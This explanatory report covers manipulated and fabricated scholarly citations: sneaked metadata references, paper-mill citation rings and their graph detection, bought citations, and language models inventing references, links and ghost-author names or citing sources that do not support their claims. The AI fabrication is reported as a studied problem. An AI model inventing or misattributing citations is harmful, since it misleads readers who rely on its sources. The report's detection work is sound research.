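Indexes such as OpenAlex count citations from the reference lists that publishers send to Crossref. If a list includes references that aren't in the paper, known as "sneaked references", the index may count them anyway.

Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of metadata manipulations*, studied the *International Journal of Innovative Science and Research Technology* after someone noticed that one of its articles had 237 citations three months after publication. They compared the journal's PDFs with its Crossref records and found 80,205 sneaked references, which are listed in an article's metadata but missing from the article itself. These were spread across 2,782 records, about 29 per record, and all cited the same journal.

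One article gained 6,059 of these sneaked references. OpenAlex listed about 1,800 citations to it, and Dimensions, another index, listed about 1,700. Only 2,782 records contained sneaked references, so some must have listed this article several times. The indexes probably counted repeats within a record only once.

The researchers compared three ways of detecting sneaked references:

- The simplest was to check whether the Crossref list was longer than the list that software extracted from the PDF. This overestimated the total by 7%, because the software often missed genuine references, and for one paper the count was wrong by 465.
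- They also looked for the PDF's last reference in the Crossref list and treated everything after it as sneaked. This gave the figure of 80,205, but it works only if the extra references come at the end.
- Finally, they searched the PDF's full text for each registered reference and counted those with no close match. This found 80,909, less than 1% more, and does not depend on where the extra references are.

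Sneaked references are much harder to detect across the whole literature. The team ran the length comparison on 47 million articles and got more than 4 million apparent mismatches. Some arose because the software had not read references in supplementary files, and the team could not reliably match the rest because of inconsistent formatting. They concluded that the attempt had failed, so nobody knows how common sneaked references are.

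The records also do not show whether anyone planted the references on purpose. It looks suspicious that all of them benefited the journal that registered them, and that the largest number in a single record grew from one in March 2024 to 71 in October. But the researchers could not rule out a technical fault, and they saw no reason to blame the authors who benefited. They found a probably innocent case at the *International Journal of Laser Dentistry*, which had extended every article's list to 155 references with the same leftover entries.

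### Why suspected mill papers collect citations

Paper mills may supply citations as well as papers. Adrian Barnett, a statistician at Queensland University of Technology, and colleagues ran the BERT classifier from the previous section on 33,159 articles published in 20 high-impact cancer journals between 2012 and 2023. The study appeared as a bioRxiv preprint and later in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The classifier flagged 4,085 articles (12.3%), according to Xu's (许, 2026) news report, *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍，部分期刊影响因子被夸大*. According to the report's headline, fake papers get twice as many citations as genuine ones.

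The flagged papers received 50% to 100% more citations than the others within one to three years of publication, according to Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026), and Xu reports that the gap narrowed later. Flagged papers mostly cited other flagged papers and received most of their citations from them. The team calculated that these papers may have raised one journal's two-year citation rate by 10% to 21% each year.

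Some of the flagged papers are probably genuine. Scancar and colleagues calculated that 30% of flags are false alarms for cancer papers in general. If the same rate applies here, about 1,200 of the 4,085 flagged papers would be genuine. The flagged papers may also be highly cited because of their topics, since mills choose fashionable ones and genuine papers on those topics get many citations too. The best evidence against this explanation is that the flagged papers had fewer readers and fewer online visits than the others, whereas a popular topic should attract readers along with citations.

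Suspect papers also receive citations that don't come from a seller or a ring. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) reports on an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers connected with the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network, a suspected paper mill. Patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cite them. *Beyond Retractions* (2026) examined 120 publications from one suspect network and found a median of 41 citations per publication, with only five uncited. Some of these citations may come from honest authors who found the papers because artificial citations had made them prominent.

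### Finding rings in a graph

Researchers look for rings by treating the literature as a graph, in which each author is a point and each citation is an arrow from the citing author to the cited one. A ring should have unusually many arrows between its members, so researchers measure reciprocity (how often a cited author cites back) and closure (how often two authors connected to the same person are also connected to each other).

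In *Citation Cliques in Low Impact Journals*, Spanakis, Alexandrou and Spinellis (2026) used Crossref records from 2020 to 2024 to compare 9,431 authors who published mostly in the least influential quarter of journals in their subject, each paired with an equally productive author who published mostly in the most influential quarter. Authors in the less influential journals cited their co-authors 6.7 times as often, and their citations were reciprocated 4.7 times as often. Both habits were still rare, and co-author citation rates averaged 0.4% for authors in the less influential journals and 0.06% for those in the more influential ones.

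The researchers then flagged 277 authors with extreme patterns, 93.5% of whom published mostly in the less influential journals. That percentage is not strong evidence, because the method gave the most weight to measures that already separated the two groups. Many of the highest-scoring authors had written only a handful of papers in small regional journals, such as a Korean journal of soil science. Authors in such a small field may have few other people to cite.

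The largest connected group of flagged authors had 23 members. Most of its citations went from members at the edge toward one central author, so searching only for authors who cite each other could miss much of such a ring.

Journals can also inflate each other's citation counts, which is called citation stacking. Clarivate, which calculates journal impact factors, excludes journals it catches doing this. *Can open citation data detect citation stacking?* (2026) tested whether outsiders could find the same journals from free data. The journal pairs it flagged had other warning signs far more often than similar pairs did, but many unusual pairs are innocent, such as a society's main journal and its companion. The test was small because Clarivate has named only 15 pairs. A check against Clarivate's 2024 and 2025 lists involved six journals, and the result was not statistically significant.

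Graphs of co-authors can reveal a different sign of fraud. People who buy places on the same paper usually don't know one another and are unlikely to work together again. Porter and McIntosh (2024), in *Identifying Fabricated Networks within Authorship-for-Sale Enterprises*, therefore looked for authors whose co-authors have few links among themselves. If an author has N co-authors, and E pairs of them have written together, the clustering coefficient is

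C = 2E / (N(N − 1)).

Someone who writes five papers with the same four colleagues has four co-authors, all linked to one another, so C is 1. Someone who buys a place on five papers, each with a different set of four strangers, has 20 co-authors. Each paper links six pairs of them, so 30 of the 190 possible pairs are linked and C is 0.16.

A low coefficient alone is weak evidence, because a statistician who helps many teams would also have one. Porter and McIntosh also required the author to have started publishing less than ten years earlier, to have more than 20 papers in one year, and to work most often with another fairly junior author. The author's network had to have a rare shape and be connected to the largest group of similar authors. They found 2,056 researchers who met all the conditions between 2020 and 2022.

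To check the method, Porter and McIntosh took 3,739 papers that contained tortured phrases or cited other problematic papers. A flagged researcher appeared on 10% of them, compared with 1.2% of randomly chosen papers. When they also counted anyone who had ever co-authored a paper with a flagged researcher, the figures were 37% and 16%. The narrow test flags suspect papers about eight times as often as random ones but misses nine in ten suspect papers, while the broad test would flag about one in six ordinary papers.

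The broad test matched 94% of the suspect papers with authors in Pakistan but only 25% of those with authors in China. Porter and McIntosh suggest that some mills may sell a whole paper to a single group, which would leave no strangers on the author list.

### Why a bought citation can escape

A bought citation looks the same in the citation graph as an honest one because it goes from a stranger's paper to the customer's, with no citation in return and no shared co-author. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the payment happens outside the citation network, so nobody can be certain from the graph alone that a citation was bought.

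Bulk sales of citations leave traces, which Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring with the c²-index, the largest number n for which n papers each cite an author at least n times. The five authors they found suspicious scored between 23 and 45, while 99% of authors with at least 100 citations in a large older database scored 12 or lower. Some Nobel laureates also have high scores, so the researchers multiply the index by the share of the author's citations that come from those n papers. No Nobel laureate had an adjusted score above 2, but 485 other authors scored 5 or more.

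This test would still miss a small purchase. If the five papers the researchers bought each cited their invented author ten times, the purchase would produce a c²-index of 5. For a real customer who already had 450 scattered, genuine citations, the 50 bought ones would be 10% of the total, giving an adjusted score of 0.5. A seller could lower the score further by spreading the citations over more papers.

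Investigators can get more evidence by reading the citing papers. References that the main text never mentions suggest that citations were bought, as does the same block of references in unrelated papers. But a seller could use a language model to write a plausible sentence around each bought citation.

### How ten fake papers outrank a genuine one

Suppose a search finds eleven papers on the same question. One is genuine, and six papers by independent groups cite it. The other ten are fakes that all cite each other, so each has nine citations. If the index sorts by citation count, all ten fakes rank above the genuine paper.

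An index could instead give more weight to citations from sources with higher standing. The Eigenfactor score that Spanakis and colleagues used does this for journals, and it ignores a journal's citations to itself. It would therefore ignore the ring's citations if all ten fakes were in the same journal, but not if they were spread across several.

A similar calculation can score individual papers, much as Google's original PageRank method scored web pages. Suppose every paper starts with 0.15 points and passes on 85% of its total score, divided equally among the papers it cites. The six papers that cite the genuine one are not cited themselves, so each has 0.15 points. If each has 30 references, it passes 0.85 × 0.15 / 30 = 0.00425 points to the genuine paper. The genuine paper then has 0.15 + 6 × 0.00425, or about 0.18 points.

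Each fake has the same score, s, and receives a ninth of what each of the other nine passes on. So s = 0.15 + 0.85 × 9 × (s/9), which gives s = 1. The fakes now outscore the genuine paper by more than before, because they pass points only to one another. The genuine paper could overtake them only if the six papers citing it had more than 5 points each.

The result changes if only papers from the index's existing trusted sources get starting points. If the six citing papers qualify but the genuine paper and the fakes do not, the genuine paper gets 6 × 0.00425, or about 0.026. The fakes' score s must satisfy s = 0.85s, so it is zero.

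| Ranking method | Genuine paper | Each fake paper | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 6 | 9 | Fakes |
| Weighted, all papers start equal | 0.18 | 1.00 | Fakes |
| Weighted, only trusted sources start with points | 0.026 | 0 | Genuine paper |

Weighting citations by standing therefore helps only if the ring cannot create that standing itself. It also puts honest work from new journals and little-known institutions at a disadvantage, because that work starts with no standing either.

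Bought citations can still get around it. If five trusted papers like the six above each cited the same fake, it would score about 0.032 and rank above the genuine paper. Ibrahim and colleagues paid $6 per citation, so five would cost $30 at that rate, although the smallest package contained 50. Their citations came from a journal that careful index curators might not trust, but the seller also advertised journals indexed in Scopus.

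It is unclear how much citation counts affect AI search tools. Citation rings can influence the order of the Google Scholar results an agent sees, but none of these studies of citation manipulation tested an AI tool with its own ranking method. Even a tool that ignores citations when ranking papers may show the counts to the language model, which could treat a high count as a sign of quality. Researchers could test this by giving an agent the same papers with different citation counts and checking whether its choice of sources changes.

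## References to papers that do not exist

Unlike a paper-mill article, which can be opened and examined, a hallucinated reference leads to no document, although it often lists authors, a journal and page numbers. Language models produce such references because, unless they search, they predict a bibliography token by token like any other text. A model learns from its training data which surnames go with a subject, how a journal numbers its volumes and what titles in the field sound like. Where it has not memorised the exact reference, it fills the gaps with likely details.

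Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, examine a citation to a nonexistent 2022 review of single-session treatments for mental health problems, credited to three psychologists. The first psychologist listed does study such treatments and has published with the other two. The volume number fits the year, the page range fits the volume, and the DOI begins like the journal's real ones. Naddaf and Quill also describe an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews containing 176 references. Nearly 20% of the references were fabricated, and 45% of the rest contained errors, often a wrong DOI.

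### From a draft to a citation index

An author who asks a chatbot for sources may paste them into a draft without looking them up. Preprint moderators and most journal reviewers do not systematically check reference lists, so an invented source can enter the citation indexes along with the real ones.

Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, found one of these references when Google Scholar alerted him that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited his work. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference gave the journal as *Nature*, and the DOI did not lead to his preprint. One of the dental paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that a language model had suggested the reference, which slipped in during drafting. The journal corrected the reference after Cabanac complained publicly.

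Most invented references go unnoticed, and they can start to look real. Google Scholar creates entries for some works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so someone who searches for an invented title may find an entry and conclude that the paper exists. Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, warn that authors can pick up fake references this way from a source they trust. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found that Google Scholar entries for nonexistent publications have become much more common since 2024.

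Sometimes a paper matching the reference can be found. Bienz and colleagues found a document on ResearchGate with the exact title of an otherwise untraceable citation. It had bulleted lists instead of paragraphs, and its figures were empty. Someone uploaded it on the day of the citing paper's submission deadline, and the same profile has since added 40 similar papers.

### An estimate from rising error rates

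Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections: arXiv, the biology preprint server bioRxiv, the social science server SSRN, and PubMed Central (PMC), an archive of full-text biomedical articles. Their method has five steps:

1. Software extracts the title from each reference and searches for it in a combined copy of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This finds 95.1% of the references.
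2. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, removes unmatched entries that are probably not academic works, such as websites. This leaves 2.33% unmatched.
3. The software extracts the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeats the search, which leaves 1.54%.
4. A search of Google Scholar removes any title that has a clear match or that several papers have cited.
5. The researchers compare the share still unmatched with its level before language models came into wide use.

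Some genuine references never match, for instance when a database does not cover the journal or the software misreads the title. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treat that level as ordinary error and count only the excess as hallucinated.

| Collection | References checked | Estimated hallucinated share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
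| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PMC (10% sample of papers) | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Extending these trends to the end of the year gives an estimate of 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PMC. The figure of 8,140 is far too large to be a count from the sample, so it must be an estimate for the whole archive.

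Zhao and colleagues consider the total conservative. Their method checks only titles, so it misses a real title with invented authors. The Google Scholar step also treats an invented title as real if several papers have already cited it. But the estimate could be too high, because it assumes that ordinary errors stayed constant. If authors began citing more works that the databases had not yet indexed, the method would count those as hallucinations too. This is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because arXiv papers with more linguistic signs of AI use had more unmatched references, as did subfields where such signs were common.

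The increase is spread across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Researchers who wrote the affected papers had published less than their peers before 2023 but had largely caught up by 2025.

The same study examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected. The share of references that were hallucinated reached 2.2%, several times the rate in accepted manuscripts. Moderators evidently reject many of these papers for other faults. But arXiv accepts most submissions, so an estimated 78.8% of the hallucinated references submitted to it still end up on the site.

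To test journals, the researchers compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions in PMC and found that 85.3% of the suspect references remained. This figure excludes rejected manuscripts, so it measures how rarely journals correct the reference lists of papers they publish. Rates were lowest in the top tenth of journals by prestige and highest in the bottom tenth, with no clear trend in between.

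### A count of individual cases

Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) looked for individual fake references instead, in *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*. They started with 2,471,758 papers published between January 2023 and February 18, 2026, from PMC's Open Access collection. These papers contained 125.6 million references, and they kept the 97.1 million with a PMID, the number PubMed gives to each article it indexes.

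Software compared each reference's details in the citing paper with the PubMed record for its PMID. When the two disagreed, further filters, including an AI model that looked for garbled versions of real titles, removed mismatches caused by formatting problems. The team then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and classified a reference as fabricated only if its title appeared in none of them.

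A screening of published biomedical papers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one. By 2025 it was one paper in 458, and between January 1 and February 18, 2026, it was one in 277. Three reviewers checked 500 entries and estimated that 91% of the references the screening system flagged as fabricated really were. In the worst example, 18 of the 30 references in a paper on urinary surgery were fabricated, many of them credited to real urologists. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers. That is a particular concern for research agents, which can use a review as a shortcut to the literature.

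The team also found patterns that suggest paper mills, including 11 papers in one surgical journal that shared the same two core authors and contained 15 fabricated references in total. Neither audit can prove that a language model wrote any particular reference.

### Why the two audits disagree

Zhao and colleagues estimate that PMC gained twice as many hallucinated references in August 2025 as Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years. PMC papers in the larger study average about 51 references, so a hallucination rate of 0.27% means roughly 1,400 hallucinated references per 10,000 papers. The *Lancet* letter reports 51.3 per 10,000 papers for the last quarter of 2025, about 1/27 of that rate.

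Much of the gap probably comes from the PMID rule. An article that does not exist has no PMID, so a reference to it enters the *Lancet* audit only if it was given another article's number. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suggests that publishers' or PMC's matching software attached most of these numbers by mistake. The letter describes the 23% of references it excluded as mainly websites, books and other unindexed material, but an invented article without a number would also have been excluded. The excluded references average 11.5 per paper, and if 1.2% of them were fake, they would account for the entire difference between the audits.

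The audits also define a fake differently. The *Lancet* team gives the example of "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID", which is probably a loose rendering of a real but much longer title, and counts it as an error rather than a fake. Zhao and colleagues would probably count such a reference as unmatched, because they search for similar wording. A chatbot that rephrases real titles would therefore raise Zhao and colleagues' larger estimate but not the *Lancet* team's smaller count. Badalova and Mayr (2026) compare the two audits in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* and note that limited database coverage can also make real references look fake.

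Topaz and colleagues did not measure recall, the share of all fakes that their system catches. Their count is best read as a minimum, made up of mostly certain cases. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues is meant to cover all fakes, but it does not identify which references are fake, so nobody can confirm it case by case.

A third measurement suggests that the *Lancet* count is much too low as an estimate of the total. For *Nature*, Naddaf and Quill worked with the company Grounded AI to screen about 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers, then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. At least 65, or 1.6% of the sample, cited a work that did not seem to exist, and further checking would probably have found more. This rate is seven times the *Lancet* rate for the same year, though the two are not strictly comparable because the *Nature* sample covered all subjects. If 1.6% held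 for all of the year's roughly 7 million scholarly publications, more than 110,000 would contain such a reference.

The audits do agree about timing. Both show the steepest rise beginning in mid-2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release.

### One hundred fakes at a leading AI conference

NeurIPS is one of the most selective conferences in AI, and three to five experts review each paper. The detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted in 2025 and reported 100 hallucinated references in 53 of them. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted the references by their most obvious fault.

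| Main fault | References |
|---|---|
| Authors, title and publication details all invented | 66 |
| Real and invented details mixed, such as a real paper with the wrong authors | 27 |
| A working identifier that leads to a different paper | 4 |
| Unfilled template, such as an author called "Firstname Lastname" | 2 |
| A plausible title that a real researcher never wrote | 1 |

Ansari also recorded a secondary fault for each reference. For 29 of them, it was a working identifier that leads to an unrelated paper, and the table lists four more such cases. A reviewer who clicked on one of these 33 links would have seen a genuine paper and might have looked no further. The coding procedure assigned two faults to each reference, which all but guaranteed the finding Ansari emphasizes, that every reference combined two kinds of fault.

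One invented reference appeared in the first version of a preprint and reappeared in a NeurIPS paper after the preprint's authors had removed it. Ansari suspects that a language model learned the reference from that first version during training and then repeated it. The NeurIPS authors could also have copied it themselves, or two models could have generated the same likely title.

Other computing conferences show the same rise. Bienz and colleagues found no untraceable references in the 2021 proceedings of four conferences, but 38 across 13 papers in 2025. All four conferences required authors to disclose their use of AI, and none of the papers mentioned using it for references. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 affected papers at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one. At SIGCSE TS, a computing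 education conference, confirmed fakes rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, according to *Testing Our Foundations* (2026).

### arXiv's ban and publishers' checks

ArXiv's one-year ban for unchecked AI output applies to every author of the paper. Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's computer science section, announced the ban and cited the rule that each author takes full responsibility for a paper's contents, "irrespective of how the contents were generated" (FlowingData, 2026). An author who never used AI can therefore be banned because a co-author included AI output without checking it. After the ban, arXiv will accept the author's papers only if a reputable venue has accepted them first, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports.

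ArXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation" for a ban, its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026). An algorithm picks out suspect papers, and readers can report any that it misses. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). The year-long ban may still deter people, since looking up a reference takes minutes. But authors can avoid a ban for fabricated references by checking that each one exists, without reading any of them.

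Many publishers and conferences now run similar checks before peer review. Naddaf and Quill report that IOP Publishing screens submissions to all the journals it owns, and that Frontiers' software flags possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts. For the AI conference ICLR 2026, GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references and sent 9,000 for manual checking. The organisers rejected every paper in which they confirmed a hallucinated reference. An editor of the *Review of International Political Economy* rejected a quarter of roughly 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references.

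People still have to check the results of reference-checking software, because it raises many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr tried five free checkers on 104 references, 33 of them faulty. The most sensitive tool caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 correct ones.

Grounded AI's chief executive says its tool finds about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published work, which suggests that publishers stop a large share of them. The 85.3% survival rate that Zhao and colleagues found is compatible with this, because they looked only at papers that journals had accepted, and most of those papers probably predate the new checks.

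Publishers have done much less about papers already in print. When Topaz and colleagues finished their audit, 98.4% of the affected papers had received no correction, retraction or other action, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). Two former editors of leading medical journals argued in *The Lancet* that a hallucinated reference should lead to retraction. Topaz told Retraction Watch that correction is fairer when a paper has one or two fake references that are incidental to its findings, because he thinks these are often honest mistakes. About 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fake references.

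### Invented links in AI answers

AI systems also give references directly to their users, mostly as web links. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links in answers from two research agents and eight chatbots with web search. If a link failed, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages. They classified the link as stale if a copy existed and as hallucinated if not. This method can mislabel a link to a real page that nobody archived.

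Between 3.0% and 13.3% of each system's links were hallucinated. The combined rate was 10.7% for the two research agents and 4.8% for the eight chatbots. The difference is due to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, which hallucinated 13.3% of its links and supplied nearly three-quarters of all the agents' links. OpenAI's agent hallucinated 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the chatbots. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, though they could not inspect how either agent works.

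Checking links removes most of the dead ones. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a tool that tests whether a link works, the share of confirmed dead links fell below 1% for all three, in one case from 16.0% to 0.6%. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because a website blocked it, but most of those in a checked sample were live. Tay tested 100 references from specialist academic search tools such as Elicit and Consensus and found that these tools almost never invent one, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation.

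### Real sources that do not support the claim

A citation can point to a real paper that does not support the claim. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gave unsolved biomedical questions and access to ten research databases to three models whose weights anyone can download. Only 0.7% of the 4,863 identifiers they cited did not exist. One of the models, GLM-5.1, then read the title and abstract for each of the three models' 4,649 real citations and judged that 15.9% did not support the claim. In one case, a model gave a roughly correct figure for a COVID-19 vaccine's effectiveness but cited a real article about eye disease.

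The 15.9% figure depends on the judge. Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the three, put it at 10.6%, and non-experts who checked a sample also flagged fewer citations than GLM-5.1 did. No medical experts have checked the results yet. GLM-5.1 also rated 46.7% of the citations as only partly supporting their claims, leaving 37.4% with full support.

Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, measured the same problem in commercial products, using 303 questions and answers collected by August 2025. They split each answer into statements and recorded which sources each statement cited. A language model then judged which sources supported each statement. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the statement it is cited for.

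Accuracy was 79% for GPT-5's research agent and 58% for Perplexity's. For Gemini's, the paper gives both 50% and 40%. GPT-5 with ordinary web search scored 31%. In some of these errors, the system cited the wrong source but another source on its list supported the statement. The judge's verdicts agreed only moderately with human annotators' verdicts, so small differences between products mean little.

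More recent models rarely cite dead links, but the pages they cite often don't support their claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on research questions. For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked, but the cited pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Every link from GPT-5.4 worked, yet fewer than half of its claims were supported. When the researchers raised the limit on its searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%.

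Part of that decline may come from the scoring. The software assigns each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, so a longer report with fewer citations per sentence would score worse even if the source was not meant to cover them all.

Checking whether a reference exists is a yes-or-no lookup, but a careless one can give the wrong answer. Jeong's first attempt mistook temporary database failures for missing records and overstated the number of invented references more than tenfold. Checking whether a source supports a claim requires obtaining the source, finding the relevant passage and deciding whether it justifies the claim, and even careful judges disagree about that decision. Venkit and colleagues could not retrieve about 15% of the cited pages. Neither check would expose a fabricated paper with a valid DOI, because the paper exists and its invented results may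 fully support the claim.

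## Invented researchers and coordinated fake experts

A reader who suspects that a reference is hallucinated can search for the paper. Showing that an author does not exist is harder, because many real researchers have little presence online. Fabricators can also give a ghost author (an invented researcher) a portrait, a university, a list of papers and some colleagues, each of which seems to confirm the others.

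### How a false expert is assembled

Anyone can type or upload most of the parts of an invented researcher's identity. A language model can supply the name and biography, and an image generator or stock photo library can supply the portrait. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) describe a philosophy website where the picture of one "teacher" includes a quill floating above her desk, and a Toronto clinic whose staff photographs load directly from a public stock-photo library. An affiliation is often just a line of text. One ghost author's paper, in a journal on a well-known list of predatory publishers, falsely lists an affiliation with Germany's Max Planck institutes.

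Publications and co-authors make an invented researcher more convincing. Suppose one person invents five researchers and uploads ten papers, each signed by all five and each citing the other nine. Each researcher now has ten papers, four collaborators and 90 citations. Someone who checks one of them finds four colleagues with matching records, but one person uploaded all of this evidence.

### The names that models choose

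Brzozowski and Chung, of the Samsung AI Center and the University of Warsaw, found ghost authors by accident. While examining models further trained on AI-written text, Brzozowski and other colleagues kept finding a "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" in unrelated subjects. Claude, Anthropic's language model, had written the text and used her as its standard fictional expert.

The pair then tested which names models invent when the user doesn't supply one. They wrote three sets of 30 prompts, asking for one, two or three fictional experts, such as the lead author of an imaginary paper or the directors of an imaginary laboratory. They gave all three sets to nine versions of Claude and to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and tested about ten versions of OpenAI's GPT, mostly with the single-expert prompts.

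The most common name differed between companies' models. When asked for a single expert, Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, gave the name Elena Vasquez in about two-thirds of its replies, and Gemini gave Aris Thorne in 93%. Elara Voss, the most common name in GPT models, peaked at 23%. Asked for two experts, Sonnet 4 gave both Vasquez and Marcus Chen in 23% of replies, and Gemini gave both Thorne and Lena Petrova in 37%. No second name regularly appeared with Voss. Asked for three, Claude Opus 4 added an Amara Okafor or Amara Okonkwo to Vasquez and Chen in 20% of replies.

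Brzozowski and Chung conclude that these names occur together far more often than they would by chance. The table gives their results for Claude's two-expert prompts as numbers of replies, and the number of joint appearances expected if the two names were unrelated.

| Claude version | Replies | Vasquez | Chen | Both | Both expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 30 | 18 | 9 | 7 | 5.4 |
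| Opus 4 | 30 | 11 | 8 | 6 | 2.9 |
| Opus 4.1 | 30 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 30 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 1.9 |
| Four later versions | 120 | 12 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 |

Across all nine versions, the names appeared together 26 times, about twice the 13 expected by chance, so the pairing seems real. Sonnet 4 produced the pairing most often, but its excess is small enough to be chance.

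Vasquez became rarer in later versions, and Brzozowski and Chung interpret this as deliberate suppression by the developer. Their tests can't show that, since a change in training data could have the same effect. The decline was also uneven. On single-expert prompts, her share fell to 6% in Sonnet 4.5 but was back at 30% in Opus 4.5, released two months later.

### Ghost authors on ResearchGate

Brzozowski and Chung next searched for the names. They reviewed the ResearchGate results by hand and kept those where they could not trace a real person, which left 436 publication records with ghost authors. They had upload dates for 239 of these.

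Pages that combined ghost surnames became much more common from December 2025 and reached 62 in April 2026. Pages that combined similar surnames with no link to AI, such as Ramirez and Liu, stayed between 2 and 11 a month. The researchers collected three pages of search results for each pair of ghost surnames but only one for each pair of ordinary surnames. That would widen the gap, but it would not explain why pages with ghost surnames increased so suddenly.

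Upload dates seem to reflect when people began mass-producing fake papers more than which model wrote them. The researchers had hoped the dates would reveal when particular models were in use, but appearances of all six ghost surnames, which come from three companies' models, jumped in the same month. Two papers listing Vasquez are also dated October 2024, seven months before the release of the earliest Claude version in the study.

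The most elaborate example is the profile of "Mei-Lin Zhang", supposedly a researcher at Covenant University in Nigeria. In May 2026 it listed 35 papers, uploaded between August 2023 and April 2026, none of which had any citations. Zhang was the last author on every paper, usually the position of the laboratory head. The topics included software security, oil refining, farming advice and medical imaging. One paper on farmers' access to markets listed Aris Thorne and Elena Vasquez as co-authors, names that Gemini and Claude, respectively, tend to produce.

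ResearchGate had verified the profile through an institutional email address, the only part of the profile that required anything from an institution. The verification shows only that the account holder could receive mail at that address. They could be a real member of the university using a false name, or someone who had gained access to another person's address. An AI agent that treated the verification as proof of identity would accept all 35 papers.

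### 1,655 records on Zenodo

Zenodo is a research repository run by CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Anyone with a free account can upload a document and receive a DOI for it, as Maiberg (2026) notes in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*. Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo for two journals that they had seen on ghost authors' papers, the *Journal of Functional Materials* and the *Journal of Computer Engineering*. Crossref has no record of either title. The search returned 1,661 records. Six were genuine papers from a real journal with a similar name, and the other 1,655 had three faults in common:

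- They claimed to come from a journal that does not exist.
- They gave publication years from 2020 to 2023, although DataCite's own timestamps show that 99% of the DOIs dated from March or April 2026.
- They had no link to a publisher's DOI, which authors normally include when they deposit a copy of a published paper.

Uploads ran at one or two a month until the end of 2025. The study counts 991 in March 2026 and 666 in April, which together exceed its own total by two, so one of the figures is slightly off. Either way, the uploader averaged about 27 records a day for two months, almost certainly with software.

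Both journals also have working websites, which publish PDFs and list registration numbers that belong to real publications. One number belongs to a Chinese journal that Scopus has indexed since 1993. The DOIs on these websites do not resolve. Brzozowski and Chung think somebody noticed this and used Zenodo to obtain working DOIs.

The most frequent authors were Elena Vasquez, with 77 papers, and Liam Chen, with 74. The researchers had not searched for Vasquez's name. However, she appears on fewer than 5% of the records, and none of the other frequent names was a favourite in the model tests. The case that all 1,655 records are fake therefore depends on the nonexistent journals and false dates, which are much stronger evidence than the names.

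A name alone doesn't show that a researcher is invented, because there are real people called Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. Brzozowski and Chung counted someone as a ghost only if they could find nobody of that name working in the stated field at the stated institution, and they accept that they may have misclassified some real researchers. An agent that rejected every paper by a Marcus Chen would discard honest work and miss fabricated papers published under less common names. Brzozowski also told Maiberg that the names may soon stop being a way to identify particular models, because text containing them is entering the training data of all models.

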